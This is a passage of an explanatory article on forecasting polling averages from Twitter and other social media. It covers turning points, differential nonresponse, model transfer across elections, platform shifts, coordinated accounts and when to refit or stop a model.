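| 4 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| 10 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| 20 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −2.7 |

The line's largest error is 1.7 points, on day 4. It does not flatten until day 10, when its window holds as many rising days as falling ones, and it is not accurate again until day 20. The online series is off only near the peak, by up to 0.2 points, because the nine-day average smooths out the sharp turn.

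A couple of such turns can greatly increase a line's RMSE for a whole campaign. If a 69-day test contains two of them and the polls are otherwise perfectly straight, the line makes no error on the straight stretches, but its RMSE for the whole test is 0.97 points. The no-change forecast misses by 0.7 points on most days, but its RMSE is lower, at 0.65. The line's RMSE in the 2016 test was 1.19, and a few sharp turns could account for much of that.

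A poll-only method that uses the latest changes recovers much faster. In the ARIMA(1,1,0) model from the earlier example, each forecast change is half the one before. On day 1 the latest change is −0.1, so the model forecasts that the average on day 8 will be 0.2 points below the peak. The true figure is 0.8 points below, so the model misses by 0.6 points, while the line misses by 1.5. Real averages are noisier than this, and one day's fall can be due to chance, but a line through three weeks of data is about the slowest reasonable method for responding to a turn.

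The 2012 US campaign shows how slowly a polling average can turn. Barack Obama did badly in his first debate with Mitt Romney on 3 October. *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reports that the aggregator Pollster.com's average stayed flat for several days and then declined slowly. A survey that the researchers ran daily on the Xbox games console showed a drop the next day. The Xbox data came from a survey, not social media, but had the same advantage of being fresh.

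### The reversals of autumn 2016

Bovet and colleagues report the same pattern for Twitter. Extrapolating the polls in a straight line predicted the Times average fairly well while the polls moved little, but it missed the reversals, which the Twitter series estimated accurately. They consider this more important than Twitter's lower overall error. They give no separate errors for the days around a reversal, so it is unclear whether Twitter also beat the ARIMA model on those days.

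They also don't count the reversals between 1 September and 8 November, but other polls allow a rough count. Clinton's lead in HuffPost's average shrank from mid-August to 9 September. *We think that weighting to past vote is important*, a YouGov article from the last days of the campaign, reports that her lead in the firm's own polls was small in September and grew to five or six points after the first debate on 26 September. The ABC News/Washington Post poll had her 2 points ahead on 22 September, 12 ahead a month later and 1 ahead at the end of October. That makes two large reversals, one upwards around the first debate and one downwards in late October. A looser definition would add some smaller ones.

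Two successes are very little evidence. Coin tosses would get the direction of both reversals right a quarter of the time, and even a method that catches only 22% of reversals in the long run would catch both about one time in 20. To do convincingly better than a coin, a method would have to get at least five reversals in a row right, which would take three presidential campaigns at two reversals per autumn. Both reversals in 2016 also involved the same two candidates and the same platform.

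### Who was posting

The Twitter series could change direction without anyone switching candidates, because it mostly followed how many of Clinton's supporters were posting. Trump's share tended to fall slightly when more of his own supporters posted, since the events that led them to post usually led even more of hers to post.

Clinton did best on Twitter during the conventions and debates, and Trump did best when her supporters tweeted less, as they did after the FBI letter of 28 October. Trump's supporters were the majority in the core of the network, which consisted almost entirely of regular users and gained fewer than 1,000 new users a day. Clinton's supporters dominated the rest of the network, which was much larger and less stable.

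Only a large change in activity moves the forecast much. Suppose 58 Clinton supporters and 42 Trump supporters post on an ordinary day. If a fifth of Clinton's supporters stop, 46 remain and her share of those posting drops from 58% to about 52%. Bovet and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.185, so her forecast poll share falls by about one point and her lead by two.

The mix of people tweeting had also changed at big events four years earlier. In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, Diaz, Gamon and colleagues analysed every English-language tweet that named Obama or Romney from August 2012 to election day. On the days of the three debates, the volume was about ten, eight and nine times that of the day before, and men's share of the tweets fell by 8, 5 and 3 percentage points. The share of tweets containing a link fell from 62% before the first debate to 12%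 on the day, as people moved from sharing articles to commenting. Diaz and colleagues conclude that a change in an unadjusted online index is more likely to reflect a change in who is taking part than a real shift in sentiment.

Seven-day forecasts from this series had a typical error of only 0.40 points. This is surprising because pollsters try to question a similar sample each time, which should make a series like this a poor guide to the polls. One possible explanation is that the people who answer polls also change with events.

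### Phantom swings

Differential nonresponse means that supporters of one side become more or less willing to answer polls than supporters of the other. Suppose a pollster calls 10,000 people, half of whom support each candidate, and 10% of each side answer, giving 500 supporters of each. After a bad debate for candidate A, only 9% of A's supporters answer, while B's supporters still answer at 10%. The sample now has 450 supporters of A and 500 of B, so A's share drops from 50% to 47.4% and A trails by more than five points, even though nobody has changed their mind.

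Gelman, Goel and colleagues argue in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that most of the movement in the 2012 polls arose this way. Obama was about 4 points ahead in mid-September, but Romney led in nine of the 12 polls that followed the first debate. The polling organisation Pew had Obama ahead by 51% to 42% in September and level with Romney at 46% just after the debate. But the share of Pew's respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, and the share who said they had voted for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed people's memories of how they voted, or the second survey had reached a different mix of people.

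Pew questioned new people each time, so its data could not settle this, but the Xbox survey could because users gave their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they signed up and could then answer a short survey every day. The researchers followed 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. The sample was unrepresentative (93% male and two thirds under 30), so they reweighted it using multilevel regression and poststratification.

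When they adjusted only for state, age, sex, race and education, roughly as many pollsters do, Obama's support fell by six points in four days, much as in the published polls. When they added party, ideology and 2008 vote, it fell by only two to three points, and he never lost the lead. Users had supplied this added information before the debate, so the debate could not have affected it. In the weeks around the debate, 0.5% of the panel moved from Obama to Romney and 0.2% the other way.

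A second panel, run by the research institute RAND, supports this. RAND paid its 3,666 members two dollars per interview, and about 80% answered each time, while Pew's response rate was below 10%. Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51% in the RAND panel, but in Pew's polls it fell from 55% to 48%.

Changes in who answered the polls accounted for between half and two thirds of the apparent drop, according to the Xbox figures. Slate's *Don't Be Fooled by Clinton-Trump Polling Bounces* (2016) puts this share at about two thirds for the 2012 swings in general, and describes willingness to answer as only loosely related to likelihood of voting.

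The remaining two or three points were a real effect of the debate. Gelman and colleagues also concede, though they call this speculative, that people who stop answering polls might be less likely to vote, in which case the polls' swings would carry some information about the election. By the third debate, Democrats were taking part in the Xbox survey as much as they had before the first, which suggests that their reluctance was temporary.

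### Were the 2016 swings phantoms too?

YouGov saw the same behaviour among its own panellists in 2016. After the release of the *Access Hollywood* recording, in which Trump boasted about groping women, Trump's supporters were 4% less likely than Clinton's to take part in its polls. After the FBI news in late October, Clinton's supporters were 3% less likely than Trump's to do so. If these are relative differences, the first would shift each candidate's share in an uncorrected poll of an evenly divided electorate by about one point, and the lead by about two.

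YouGov corrects for this by weighting its samples to match how people voted in 2012. When it reinterviewed the same people after the *Access Hollywood* recording, the two later debates and the FBI news, it found almost no net change. But after the first debate, it reinterviewed 2,132 people and found that 95% of Clinton's supporters and 91% of Trump's had stayed with their candidate, and that her lead had grown by almost four points. So the upward reversal in late September was at least partly real, although some polls showed a change of ten points.

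The case for phantom swings is weaker for the end of the campaign, because a series of polls can look steady when it is missing a real movement. *First Thoughts on Polling Problems in the 2016 U.S. Elections*, by Douglas Rivers, who worked at YouGov and co-wrote the 2012 study, reports that YouGov's daily model ended with Clinton 3.8 points ahead. She won the popular vote by 2.1 points.

Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2017), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, found a late shift toward Trump in some states. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania made up their minds in the last week. They favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. In Wisconsin, this moved the margin almost 4 points toward Trump compared with an even split. National polls, which on average had Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, were off by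 much less than the polls in those states.

### A shared cause, and how to test for it

These findings suggest a possible reason the Twitter series predicted the polls in 2016. When bad news discourages a candidate's supporters, they post less, so the candidate's share on Twitter falls within a day. They also answer fewer polls, so new polls get worse for the candidate, and the poll average falls over the following ten days or so. Twitter would then lead the poll average at a reversal even if few voters had changed their minds.

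Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. The FBI letter fits it best, because afterward fewer of Clinton's supporters posted on Twitter and fewer answered YouGov's surveys. The *Access Hollywood* recording fits it less well. Trump's supporters became less willing to answer YouGov, but the number of them posting on Twitter was fairly steady throughout the campaign, so his share there would have fallen mostly because more of Clinton's supporters posted.

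By the calculations above, a one-point change in a poll share corresponds to a gap of about 4% in willingness to answer, or a drop of about 20% in the number of Clinton supporters posting. For the hypothesis to hold, posting would have to be about five times as sensitive to mood as answering a survey. This is plausible, because people post on their own initiative but answer a survey when someone asks them.

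Researchers could separate changes in enthusiasm from changes of mind in several ways:

| Comparison | If enthusiasm drives both series | If changed minds drive both |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter against polls weighted by past vote | Twitter tracks them worse than it tracks other polls | Twitter tracks both about equally |
| Clinton supporters posting against Democrats in polls' raw samples | They rise and fall together | Little relation |
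| The same users before and after an event | Many go silent and few switch | A measurable number switch |
| Twitter reweighted so each camp of past voters keeps a fixed share | It stops predicting unweighted polls | It still predicts them |

The first two comparisons need only polls that publish their weighting methods and the make-up of their samples. The third treats social media users as a panel and tracks individuals over time, as Diaz and colleagues recommend. Its weakness is that users who go silent might have switched sides, so a researcher would want to survey some of them.

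The cause of the drop matters little to an analyst who only wants to predict next week's poll average, as long as the pattern lasts, but it matters a great deal to one who uses the average to decide where to campaign. If enthusiasm explains the drop, the forecast can be right about the polls while the campaign spends money trying to win back voters it never lost.

### Two other sudden events

A snap referendum is an extreme case of abrupt change, because there may be no past polls to extrapolate. On 27 June 2015 the Greek government announced a vote on its creditors' bailout terms, to be held eight days later. *Nowcasting the Stance of Social Media Users in a Sudden Vote* (Tsakalidis, Cristea and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model could classify individual Twitter users as YES or NO voters on each day of that period, using only data available by that day.

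The researchers had no labelled examples for a question that had only just arisen, so they used an older question, austerity, on which Greek parties had already taken sides. They labelled 2,121 users as pro-austerity or anti-austerity according to which politicians they had mostly retweeted before the announcement, and trained the model on what these users posted and whom they retweeted. Two of the researchers labelled another 2,197 users by hand for the test.

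Each model's score was its average F1 across the two camps. A model that labelled everyone NO would score 44 out of 100, because 77% of the test users were NO voters. Over the nine daily tests, the best model using text alone averaged 80, and the best model combining text with retweets averaged 88. Retweets were more informative than words because the two camps' retweeting began to diverge as soon as the government announced the vote.

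These scores are probably too high for ordinary users, as the researchers acknowledge, because everyone in the test set had used more than three hashtags that signalled a side. The test also measured how well the model sorted users and did not compare its results with polls. Even perfect labels would have given a poor estimate of the vote, because NO won 61.3%, almost 16 points below its share of the test users. The 2016 method corrects the level by fitting a slope and an intercept to past polls. Twitter is quickest to provide a direction in a sudden vote, but there may be no past polls to fit, and without them the forecaster can't convert that direction into a percentage.

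Official economic statistics offer a longer record of sudden changes. Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025), in *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, used posts from the Reddit forum r/europe to estimate each month's inflation and unemployment before the official release. A language model labelled each post and comment as pointing to a rise, a fall or neither. The researchers compared the resulting forecasts for 2018 to 2023 with those of a simple model that used only the previous month's official figure.

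The best Reddit series cut the RMSE by 28% for inflation and 17% for unemployment, though the improvement for unemployment was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement for unemployment came during the COVID-19 recession, and most of the improvement for inflation came during the high inflation that followed. The simple model missed a few large shocks badly, but otherwise the two models did about equally well.

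The inflation results include one clear reversal. Inflation swaps, financial contracts whose prices reflect expected inflation, gave better forecasts than Reddit while inflation was rising, but Reddit did better once inflation began to fall. Differential nonresponse can't explain this, because statisticians calculate inflation from shop prices, not from a survey that dispirited people may not answer. This result is therefore better evidence than the 2016 polls that social media can show a real change in direction early.

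The size of the gain is less certain. Boss and colleagues built 120 Reddit series for each target, with different smoothing windows and rules for counting comments, and reported the one with the smallest error over the test period. A forecaster in 2018 could not have known which of the 120 to pick. Some social media series also missed changes in the polls. The "jobs" tweets, for example, missed a rise in economic confidence in 2008.

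### Scoring forecasts of turning points

Researchers have to count false alarms as well as hits, because a method that predicts a reversal every week will never miss one. Before looking at any forecasts, they need to define a reversal. For example, they might require the average to move at least half a point one way over two weeks and then at least half a point the other way over the next two. They also need to define an alarm, such as a seven-day forecast below today's average when the average has been rising, or above it when the average has been falling.

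The scores are the ones researchers use for classifiers:

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here are three invented methods over ten weeks with two reversals:

| Method | Alarms | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm every week | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| One correct alarm | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
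| Straight line before the turn | 0 | 0 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A straight line fitted to a steady rise always forecasts a further rise, so it cannot predict a reversal. The line will therefore always lose to another method if the two are compared only on days when the polls reverse. Researchers should also look at every day on which the other method signalled a reversal, whether or not one followed. Bovet and colleagues report that Twitter followed the reversals in 2016, but not how often it signalled a reversal that didn't happen.

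We can roughly estimate when false alarms would be a problem if we assume that the Twitter forecasts had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.40 points, and that the poll average rises or falls at a constant rate except when it reverses. We also assume that two of ten separate weeks contain a reversal and that the forecaster issues one forecast a week.

| Daily change in the average | Chance of catching a reversal | Chance of a false alarm in another week | Expected precision |
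|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 96% | 4% | 0.86 |
| 0.03 points | 70% | 30% | 0.37 |

The forecasts are almost always on the right side of today's average when trends are steep, but nearly two-thirds of alarms are false when trends are gentle. To reduce false alarms, the forecaster could raise one only when the forecast is at least 0.4 points past today's average. With gentle trends, this cuts the chance of a false alarm from 30% to 6%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a reversal from 70% to about a third.

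A count of hits leaves out timing. An alarm on the day of the peak is more useful than one five days later, though in the first worked example even the later alarm would come five days before the 21-day line goes flat. Researchers can report the median number of days between each alarm and the turn, using the polling average as published at the time, because later revisions can move the date of the peak.

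## Why a working model may fail on the next election

Bovet and colleagues tested their Twitter method on a single campaign. It will work in another only if the link between posts and polls holds with new candidates, new issues and different users. Few researchers have checked whether such links last, and those who did mostly found that they weakened or disappeared.

### A model that worked in 2010 and failed in 2012

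In *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, Huberty (2013) trained a model on the 2010 US House elections and used it to forecast the 2012 ones. He collected tweets that named candidates, about 260,000 for 313 districts in 2010 and 1.3 million for 369 districts in 2012. For each race, he replaced the candidates' names with party labels and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared. The model learned from the 2010 results which word pairs went with a win for each party. Before the 2012 vote, Huberty released his code and published new forecasts every day.

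One study that predicted House election results compared its model with a rule that always picks the incumbent, because most incumbents win. Models trained on past polls make the same assumption as that study's model: the words that accompany rising support in one campaign will do so in the next.

| Election | Seats held by | Races | Model correct | Incumbent rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Democrats | 200 | 86% | 69% |
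| 2010 | Republicans | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012 | Democrats | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012 | Republicans | 189 | 90% | 91% |
| 2012 | Nobody (new districts) | 21 | 67% | None |

In seats held by Democrats, the model's accuracy was almost the same in 2010 and 2012. The rule's accuracy rose from 69% to 90%, because Democrats lost nearly a third of these seats in 2010 and only a tenth in 2012. The model beat the rule by 17 points in 2010 but trailed it by 5 in 2012. Judged by its accuracy alone, the model would seem to have transferred well.

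Many of the most influential word pairs identified the incumbent, such as "rep" followed by a candidate's name, and these still worked in 2012. Others came from debates in 2010, such as "4 hcr", short for "for health care reform". Huberty concluded that this second group no longer worked, even though the two elections were about similar issues.

He also tested a simpler model that predicted the Republican share of the vote from the previous result and the Republican candidate's share of mentions. The coefficient on mentions was statistically significant, but increasing the candidate's share of mentions from 40% to 60% added only 1.1 points to the predicted vote. Removing mentions raised the typical error on the data used to fit the model only from 9.2 to 9.3 points. In races decided by 10 points or less, the full model picked 63% of the winners in 2010 and 53%, barely better than chance,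 in 2012.

In *The Tweets-Votes Curve*, a comment on a study of 406 House races, Gelman suggests why a mention count can correlate with votes and still be of little use. He points out that fringe candidates get fewer mentions than strong ones, and that most of these races are predictable anyway.

Huberty (2015) wrote in *Can we vote with our tweet?* that every known method had failed when used to forecast an election in advance. He blamed the data, because he thought social media would probably never give a stable picture of the electorate. Cerina's live polls of X accounts in 2024 are the best counterexample so far. They did about as well as an average pollster, but only after he reweighted the accounts by demographics and past vote.

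The 2016 method avoids part of Huberty's problem because Bovet and colleagues built the hashtag list, the classifier and the scaling from summer data from the campaign they were predicting, so the relationship only had to hold from summer to autumn. A forecaster who reused the 2016 slope of 0.185 in the next campaign would be relying on a number that depends on how readily one candidate's supporters stopped posting. If the true slope in the next campaign were 0.4, a five-point change online would mean a two-point change in the polls, but the reused slope would predict a change of 0.9 points.

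### When the online series moves and the polls don't

Jungherr and colleagues compared tweets about eight German parties with the polls of seven institutes from July 2013 to the federal election on 22 September. For every party except the Greens, the share of mentions varied more than support in the polls, often much more. For the conservative CDU/CSU, the standard deviation was about one point in the polls and 2.8 points in mentions. For the Pirate Party, it was 0.6 points in the polls and 4.3 in mentions. The Pirates had many supporters online and received 29% of the hashtag mentions, but only 2.2% of the votes for these parties.

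Mentions of a party jumped on days with political news, whether or not the news was good for the party. Mentions of the liberal FDP peaked around 15 September, when the party failed to win seats in the Bavarian state parliament. The highest correlations with the polls were 0.28 for counts of party names and 0.34 for hashtags, both for the Alternative für Deutschland.

The German polls hardly moved, so this result is weaker evidence against social media than it looks. At 40% support, a poll of 2,000 people has a standard error of 1.1 points, so sampling noise alone could explain nearly all the variation in the CDU/CSU's figures, and no measure of opinion correlates well with noise. The researchers also caution that the campaign was uneventful and that few Germans used Twitter. Their evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that mention counts can swing widely while support stays steady.

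A forecaster who fitted the 2016 formula to such data would notice the problem in the slope, which equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. For the CDU/CSU, with a same-day correlation of 0.03, the slope would be about 0.01, so the tweets would have almost no effect and the forecast would be nearly constant.

### When the two agree over years but not over months

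In a longer comparison, Pasek, McClain and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President?*, set 120 million tweets containing "Obama" against Gallup's daily survey of his approval from January 2009 to September 2014. They scored the tweets with a list of positive and negative words and smoothed both series. The correlation depended heavily on the time span:

| Comparison | Correlation |
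|---|---|
| Whole period, smoothed | 0.67 |
| Whole period, daily values | 0.44 |
| Whole period, smoothed, long-term trend removed | 0.18 |
| Average of all one-year windows, smoothed | 0.18 |

The correlation was negative in 28% of the one-year windows. Survey noise explains little of this, because the smoothing pooled about six weeks of answers from several thousand people at a time. Obama's approval and tweet sentiment both fell over the years, and this shared decline produced most of the overall correlation. Sentiment also moved for reasons that had little to do with his job performance. It was highest on the day he received the Nobel Peace Prize, and it dropped sharply when hackers used the Associated Press account to falsely report that explosions had injured him.

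Pasek and colleagues then searched 828 combinations of demographic groups for a mix whose approval matched the tweets better. Approval in the best mix had a correlation with the tweets of 0.90 over the whole period and an average of 0.69 in one-year windows. This mix gave the largest weights to Republicans without a high school diploma and people with postgraduate education who earned $36,000 to $48,000. A search that wide can produce a good match by chance, and they had no separate data to test it on.

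Campaigns last months, so the one-year figure is the better guide to what a forecaster can expect from this kind of sentiment score. An operator can run the same check by computing the correlation separately for each month or two of past data. If the correlation is high over the whole period but keeps changing sign from one stretch to the next, the sentiment score and the polls probably share only a trend.

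### What the reviews of the field found

Gayo-Avello (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data*, found that all the studies he reviewed made their predictions after the election results were known. About half of the 16 attempts succeeded, which is close to chance when most races have two serious contenders. Counting tweets gave smaller errors than simply repeating each party's share from the previous election in only three of six elections.

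One of his tests shows why classifier errors may not cancel out. On election day in 2008, some users announced their vote with the hashtag #twitvote, and 86% of them had voted for Obama. A word-list method was correct for 89% of the users it labelled Obama voters, but for only 18% of those it labelled McCain voters. Random labels in the correct proportions would have been correct for 86% and 14%.

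The next large review, *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020), covered 74 studies and found that their predictions were on average less accurate than surveys. The mean absolute error was 6.4 points for word lists and 3.6 points for sentiment models trained with machine learning. For estimates of polls rather than votes, it was 3.9 points. Bovet and colleagues' error of 0.40 is much smaller partly because they took the level of support from the polls.

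*From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts* (Maruyama and Digiampietri, 2026) reviewed 80 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found no evidence that social media had caught up with surveys. Researchers still struggled to transfer a model from one setting to another. In 21 of the studies, researchers judged their predictions without a numerical score, by comparing charts or describing the match in words. Most of the studies were about election results, so they provide little evidence about forecasting a poll average a week ahead.

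### Better stance measurement answers part of the criticism

Much of the bad forecasting record comes from crude methods. Gayo-Avello himself argued that researchers had mostly used simple word lists and that better sentiment analysis could improve the forecasts. In the 2016 data, a stance classifier tracked the polls far better than mention counts or sentiment scores, and language models now make such classifiers easier to build.

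The meta-analysis supports this reply only weakly. Machine learning had smaller errors than word lists, but word lists explained more of the variation in results, with an average R² of 0.69 against 0.41 for machine learning. Skoric and colleagues calculated the two measures from different numbers of estimates, covering different elections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

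Measuring stance does not answer Huberty's main objection either, because even perfect labels leave out supporters who have stopped posting or left the platform. His own word-pair model, which was more elaborate than a mention count, also failed in 2012. Reweighting by past vote partly corrects for the missing supporters, provided that enough users from each camp remain.

### The people who post have changed

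Since 2020, Democrats have largely stopped posting on X, the platform that Bovet and colleagues used. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) used the American National Election Studies to estimate who posts about politics on X, weighting respondents by how often they said they posted. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts was about 56 points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points. Total posting fell by almost half, mostly because Democrats posted less, though many of them still visited the site.

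Suppose a forecaster had fitted a formula with the 2016 slope to posts from 2020 and reused it in 2024. The Democratic share of posts, excluding other candidates, fell from 78% to about 41.5% between those elections. The formula would have predicted a 6.8-point fall in the Democrat's poll share, but the Democratic share of the two-party vote fell by about 3 points. Counting users instead of posts would have reduced the error, since the balance among users changed far less.

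A swing of that size, spread evenly over four years, would move the forecast by only about 0.3 points over ten weeks of a campaign, and a forecaster could correct that by refitting once or twice. But people don't leave a platform at a steady rate. If many of one side's supporters move to another platform in the same week, the series drops as it does after bad news for their candidate, but it doesn't recover.

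The people who still post are also less like ordinary voters. Törnberg found that people who like their own party and dislike the other post the most, and that this pattern had become stronger on X by 2024. Committed partisans rarely change their minds, so changes in their posts reflect their mood more than the views of undecided voters.

No single replacement for Twitter has as many users from both parties as Twitter had in 2016. In a survey from February to June 2025, 37% of US adults said they used TikTok, 26% Reddit, 21% X and 4% Bluesky, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*. Republicans are the majority on X, and Democrats are the majority on Reddit and Bluesky, as Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized reflecting a hyper partisan America* reports from Pew's data. TikTok also leaned clearly Democratic in Törnberg's 2024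 figures.

If Democrats move from X to Bluesky, a series built from X alone shows a loss of support for the party even if no one has changed their vote. Combining the platforms avoids this error if each person is counted once, but it is hard to tell when two accounts belong to the same person. The forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give each platform.

### Coordinated accounts and machine-written posts

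The 2016 formula offers some protection against manipulation because its slope is small. To lower Clinton's forecast share by one point, a campaign would have had to lower her share of users by 5.4 points. With 375,000 people posting a day and 58% of them supporting her, that would have taken about 38,500 additional pro-Trump accounts posting every day throughout the smoothing window.

In 2016, repeated text or the use of automation software would probably have exposed that many fake accounts. A language model can now write different posts for each account in a consistent voice, so repetition is no longer a reliable way to find them. Distorting a smaller sample also takes fewer fake accounts. If a forecaster reads 1,000 accounts a day, about 100 convincing fakes among them would have the same effect.

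Leaving bad content in the data can make a model much less accurate. Maruyama and Digiampietri cite a 2024 study in which Qorib and Kim removed false messages and their model's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 86.3%. This is one result, and a method for finding false claims would not necessarily find fake accounts that post ordinary opinions.

### Polls that users run on X

X also lets any user post a poll, and some of these polls attract millions of votes. Using them doesn't require classifying posts, but they can be biased. Dolan (2024), in *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias*, reports on a study by Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues of 1,753 such polls about the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. In the 2020 polls, Trump's support was 17 points higher than in conventional polls, and it reached 86% in some of the most popular ones.

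The people who wrote these polls were more often young, male and conservative than the public, and those who shared or liked them leaned further right. Automated accounts were four times as likely as people to retweet them. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the researchers, told Dolan that his group had bought votes in X polls. X removed the fake votes from the count that the poll's author sees, but left them in the public count.

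A large number of votes does not make a social media poll accurate. In August 2024, Elon Musk ran a poll that had Trump beating Kamala Harris by 73% to 27%, with 5 million votes. A random poll that size would have a sampling error of 0.02 points. Trump won about 51% of the two-party vote, so the poll overstated his share by about 22 points.

The researchers reduced the error to as little as 1 or 2 points by estimating users' age, sex and politics and reweighting the users to match the population. But Grabowicz said that the bias was larger in 2024 than in 2016 or 2020. A correction fitted to the 2020 polls would therefore have been too small in 2024.

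### The same failure in Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of an online signal that became a worse measure of what it was meant to estimate. From 2008, Google used the volume of certain searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From August 2011, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season they were about double the official figure.

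*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) compared three ways to estimate current flu levels. Google's estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.486. A model that used only CDC data at least two weeks old had an error of 0.311. A model that combined Google's estimates with the CDC data had an error of 0.232, a quarter less than with the CDC data alone.

The combination worked because Google's errors persisted. If the estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, and the official data showed by how much. Google may have caused some of the error itself, because it had started to suggest related searches to people who weren't ill.

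A poll forecaster is in a similar position, with the poll average in place of the CDC data. A Twitter series that goes uncorrected for a year can easily predict worse than last week's poll average. But if the forecaster subtracts the series' recent errors, or puts it and the poll average into one regression, even a drifting series can improve the forecast, as long as it drifts little between one week's polls and the next.

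### How much even a perfect forecast could gain

Poll averages usually move little in a week, and a forecast can beat the no-change forecast by at most the size of that movement. Clinton's lead shrank by about one point a week in the late summer of 2016. Silver Bulletin's figure for Trump's approval fell by 0.4 points a week in November 2026.

A perfect forecast of the poll average would also inherit any error in the polls. In 2016 the national polls had Clinton ahead by 3.2 points on average, and she won the popular vote by 2.1, a miss of 1.1. In 2024 the final FiveThirtyEight and Silver Bulletin averages had Harris about one point ahead, and Trump won the popular vote by 1.5, a miss of about 2.5.

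Someone might use a forecast of next week's poll average to predict the vote. Suppose the average typically moves by one point in the coming week, and this movement is unrelated to the polls' final error. The combined error is then the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. The table gives the typical error in the lead, in points.

| Forecast of next week's average | Error against the average | Error against the vote, polls off by 1.1 | Error against the vote, polls off by 2.5 |
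|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| As accurate as Twitter in 2016 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Perfect | 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

If the polls were as wrong as in 2024, a perfect forecast of the polling average would reduce the error against the vote by only 7%, and a forecast as accurate as the 2016 Twitter series would reduce it by less than 3%. Someone who cares only about the election result would gain far more from finding out why polls are wrong than from predicting them a week early.

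### Signs that it is time to refit or stop

Refitting the formula to recent polls can fix some failures, such as those caused by a shift in who posts, which mostly changes the intercept. New slogans require a new classifier. Refitting doesn't help when the posts no longer contain any information that the polls lack.

The forecast's own error is the simplest thing to watch. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a typical error of 0.40 points in the share, two successive weekly forecasts would miss by more than 0.4 points on the same side about one time in 20, and by more than 0.8 points about one time in 1,000. Two such misses above 0.4 are a reason to look for a cause, and two above 0.8 are a reason to refit the model. The operator should use forecasts made a week apart, because daily ones overlap.

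The classifier needs a separate check. In the earlier example, a new slogan cut its accuracy on one camp's tweets from 80% to 70%, which raised Clinton's measured share by 4.5 points and would raise her forecast by 0.8 points. Hand-labeling 200 new tweets from each camp every two weeks would usually reveal a drop in accuracy that large.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two weekly forecasts in a row miss by more than 0.8 points on the same side | The level of the online series has shifted | Refit the intercept, then the slope if misses continue |
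| Accuracy on hand-labelled tweets falls for one camp only | New slogans, names or irony | Retrain the classifier and recalculate the whole series |
| One camp's daily number of users falls for weeks with no news to explain it | Supporters are leaving the platform | Reweight by past vote, or stop if too few remain |
| Support jumps on one platform only, mostly among new accounts | Coordinated posting | Remove the accounts and hold the forecast until the cause is clear |
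| The platform changes its search or access rules | The new posts are a different sample | Start a new series and fit it from scratch |
| The aggregator changes its formula | The lead and the level have both changed | Refit to the average as recalculated under the new formula |
| The best lead sits at the edge of the range searched | The match is probably accidental | Stop |
| The refitted slope is near zero or negative | The series no longer follows support | Stop |
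| Over the last two months, polls and posts together predict no better than polls alone | The posts add nothing | Stop |

There may not be enough time to refit the model before the election. If the platform changes in early October, the operator will have only about four independent weeks of paired online and poll figures by election day, too few to estimate a slope, an intercept and a lead time. After such a change, a poll-only forecast is safer.

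The operator should write down these limits before the campaign starts. If the forecast disagrees with the polls in October, the operator can easily believe that the social media series has detected a reversal early, and sometimes it will have. If the polls then move away from the forecast for two weeks, a limit set in the summer makes it harder to justify waiting longer.
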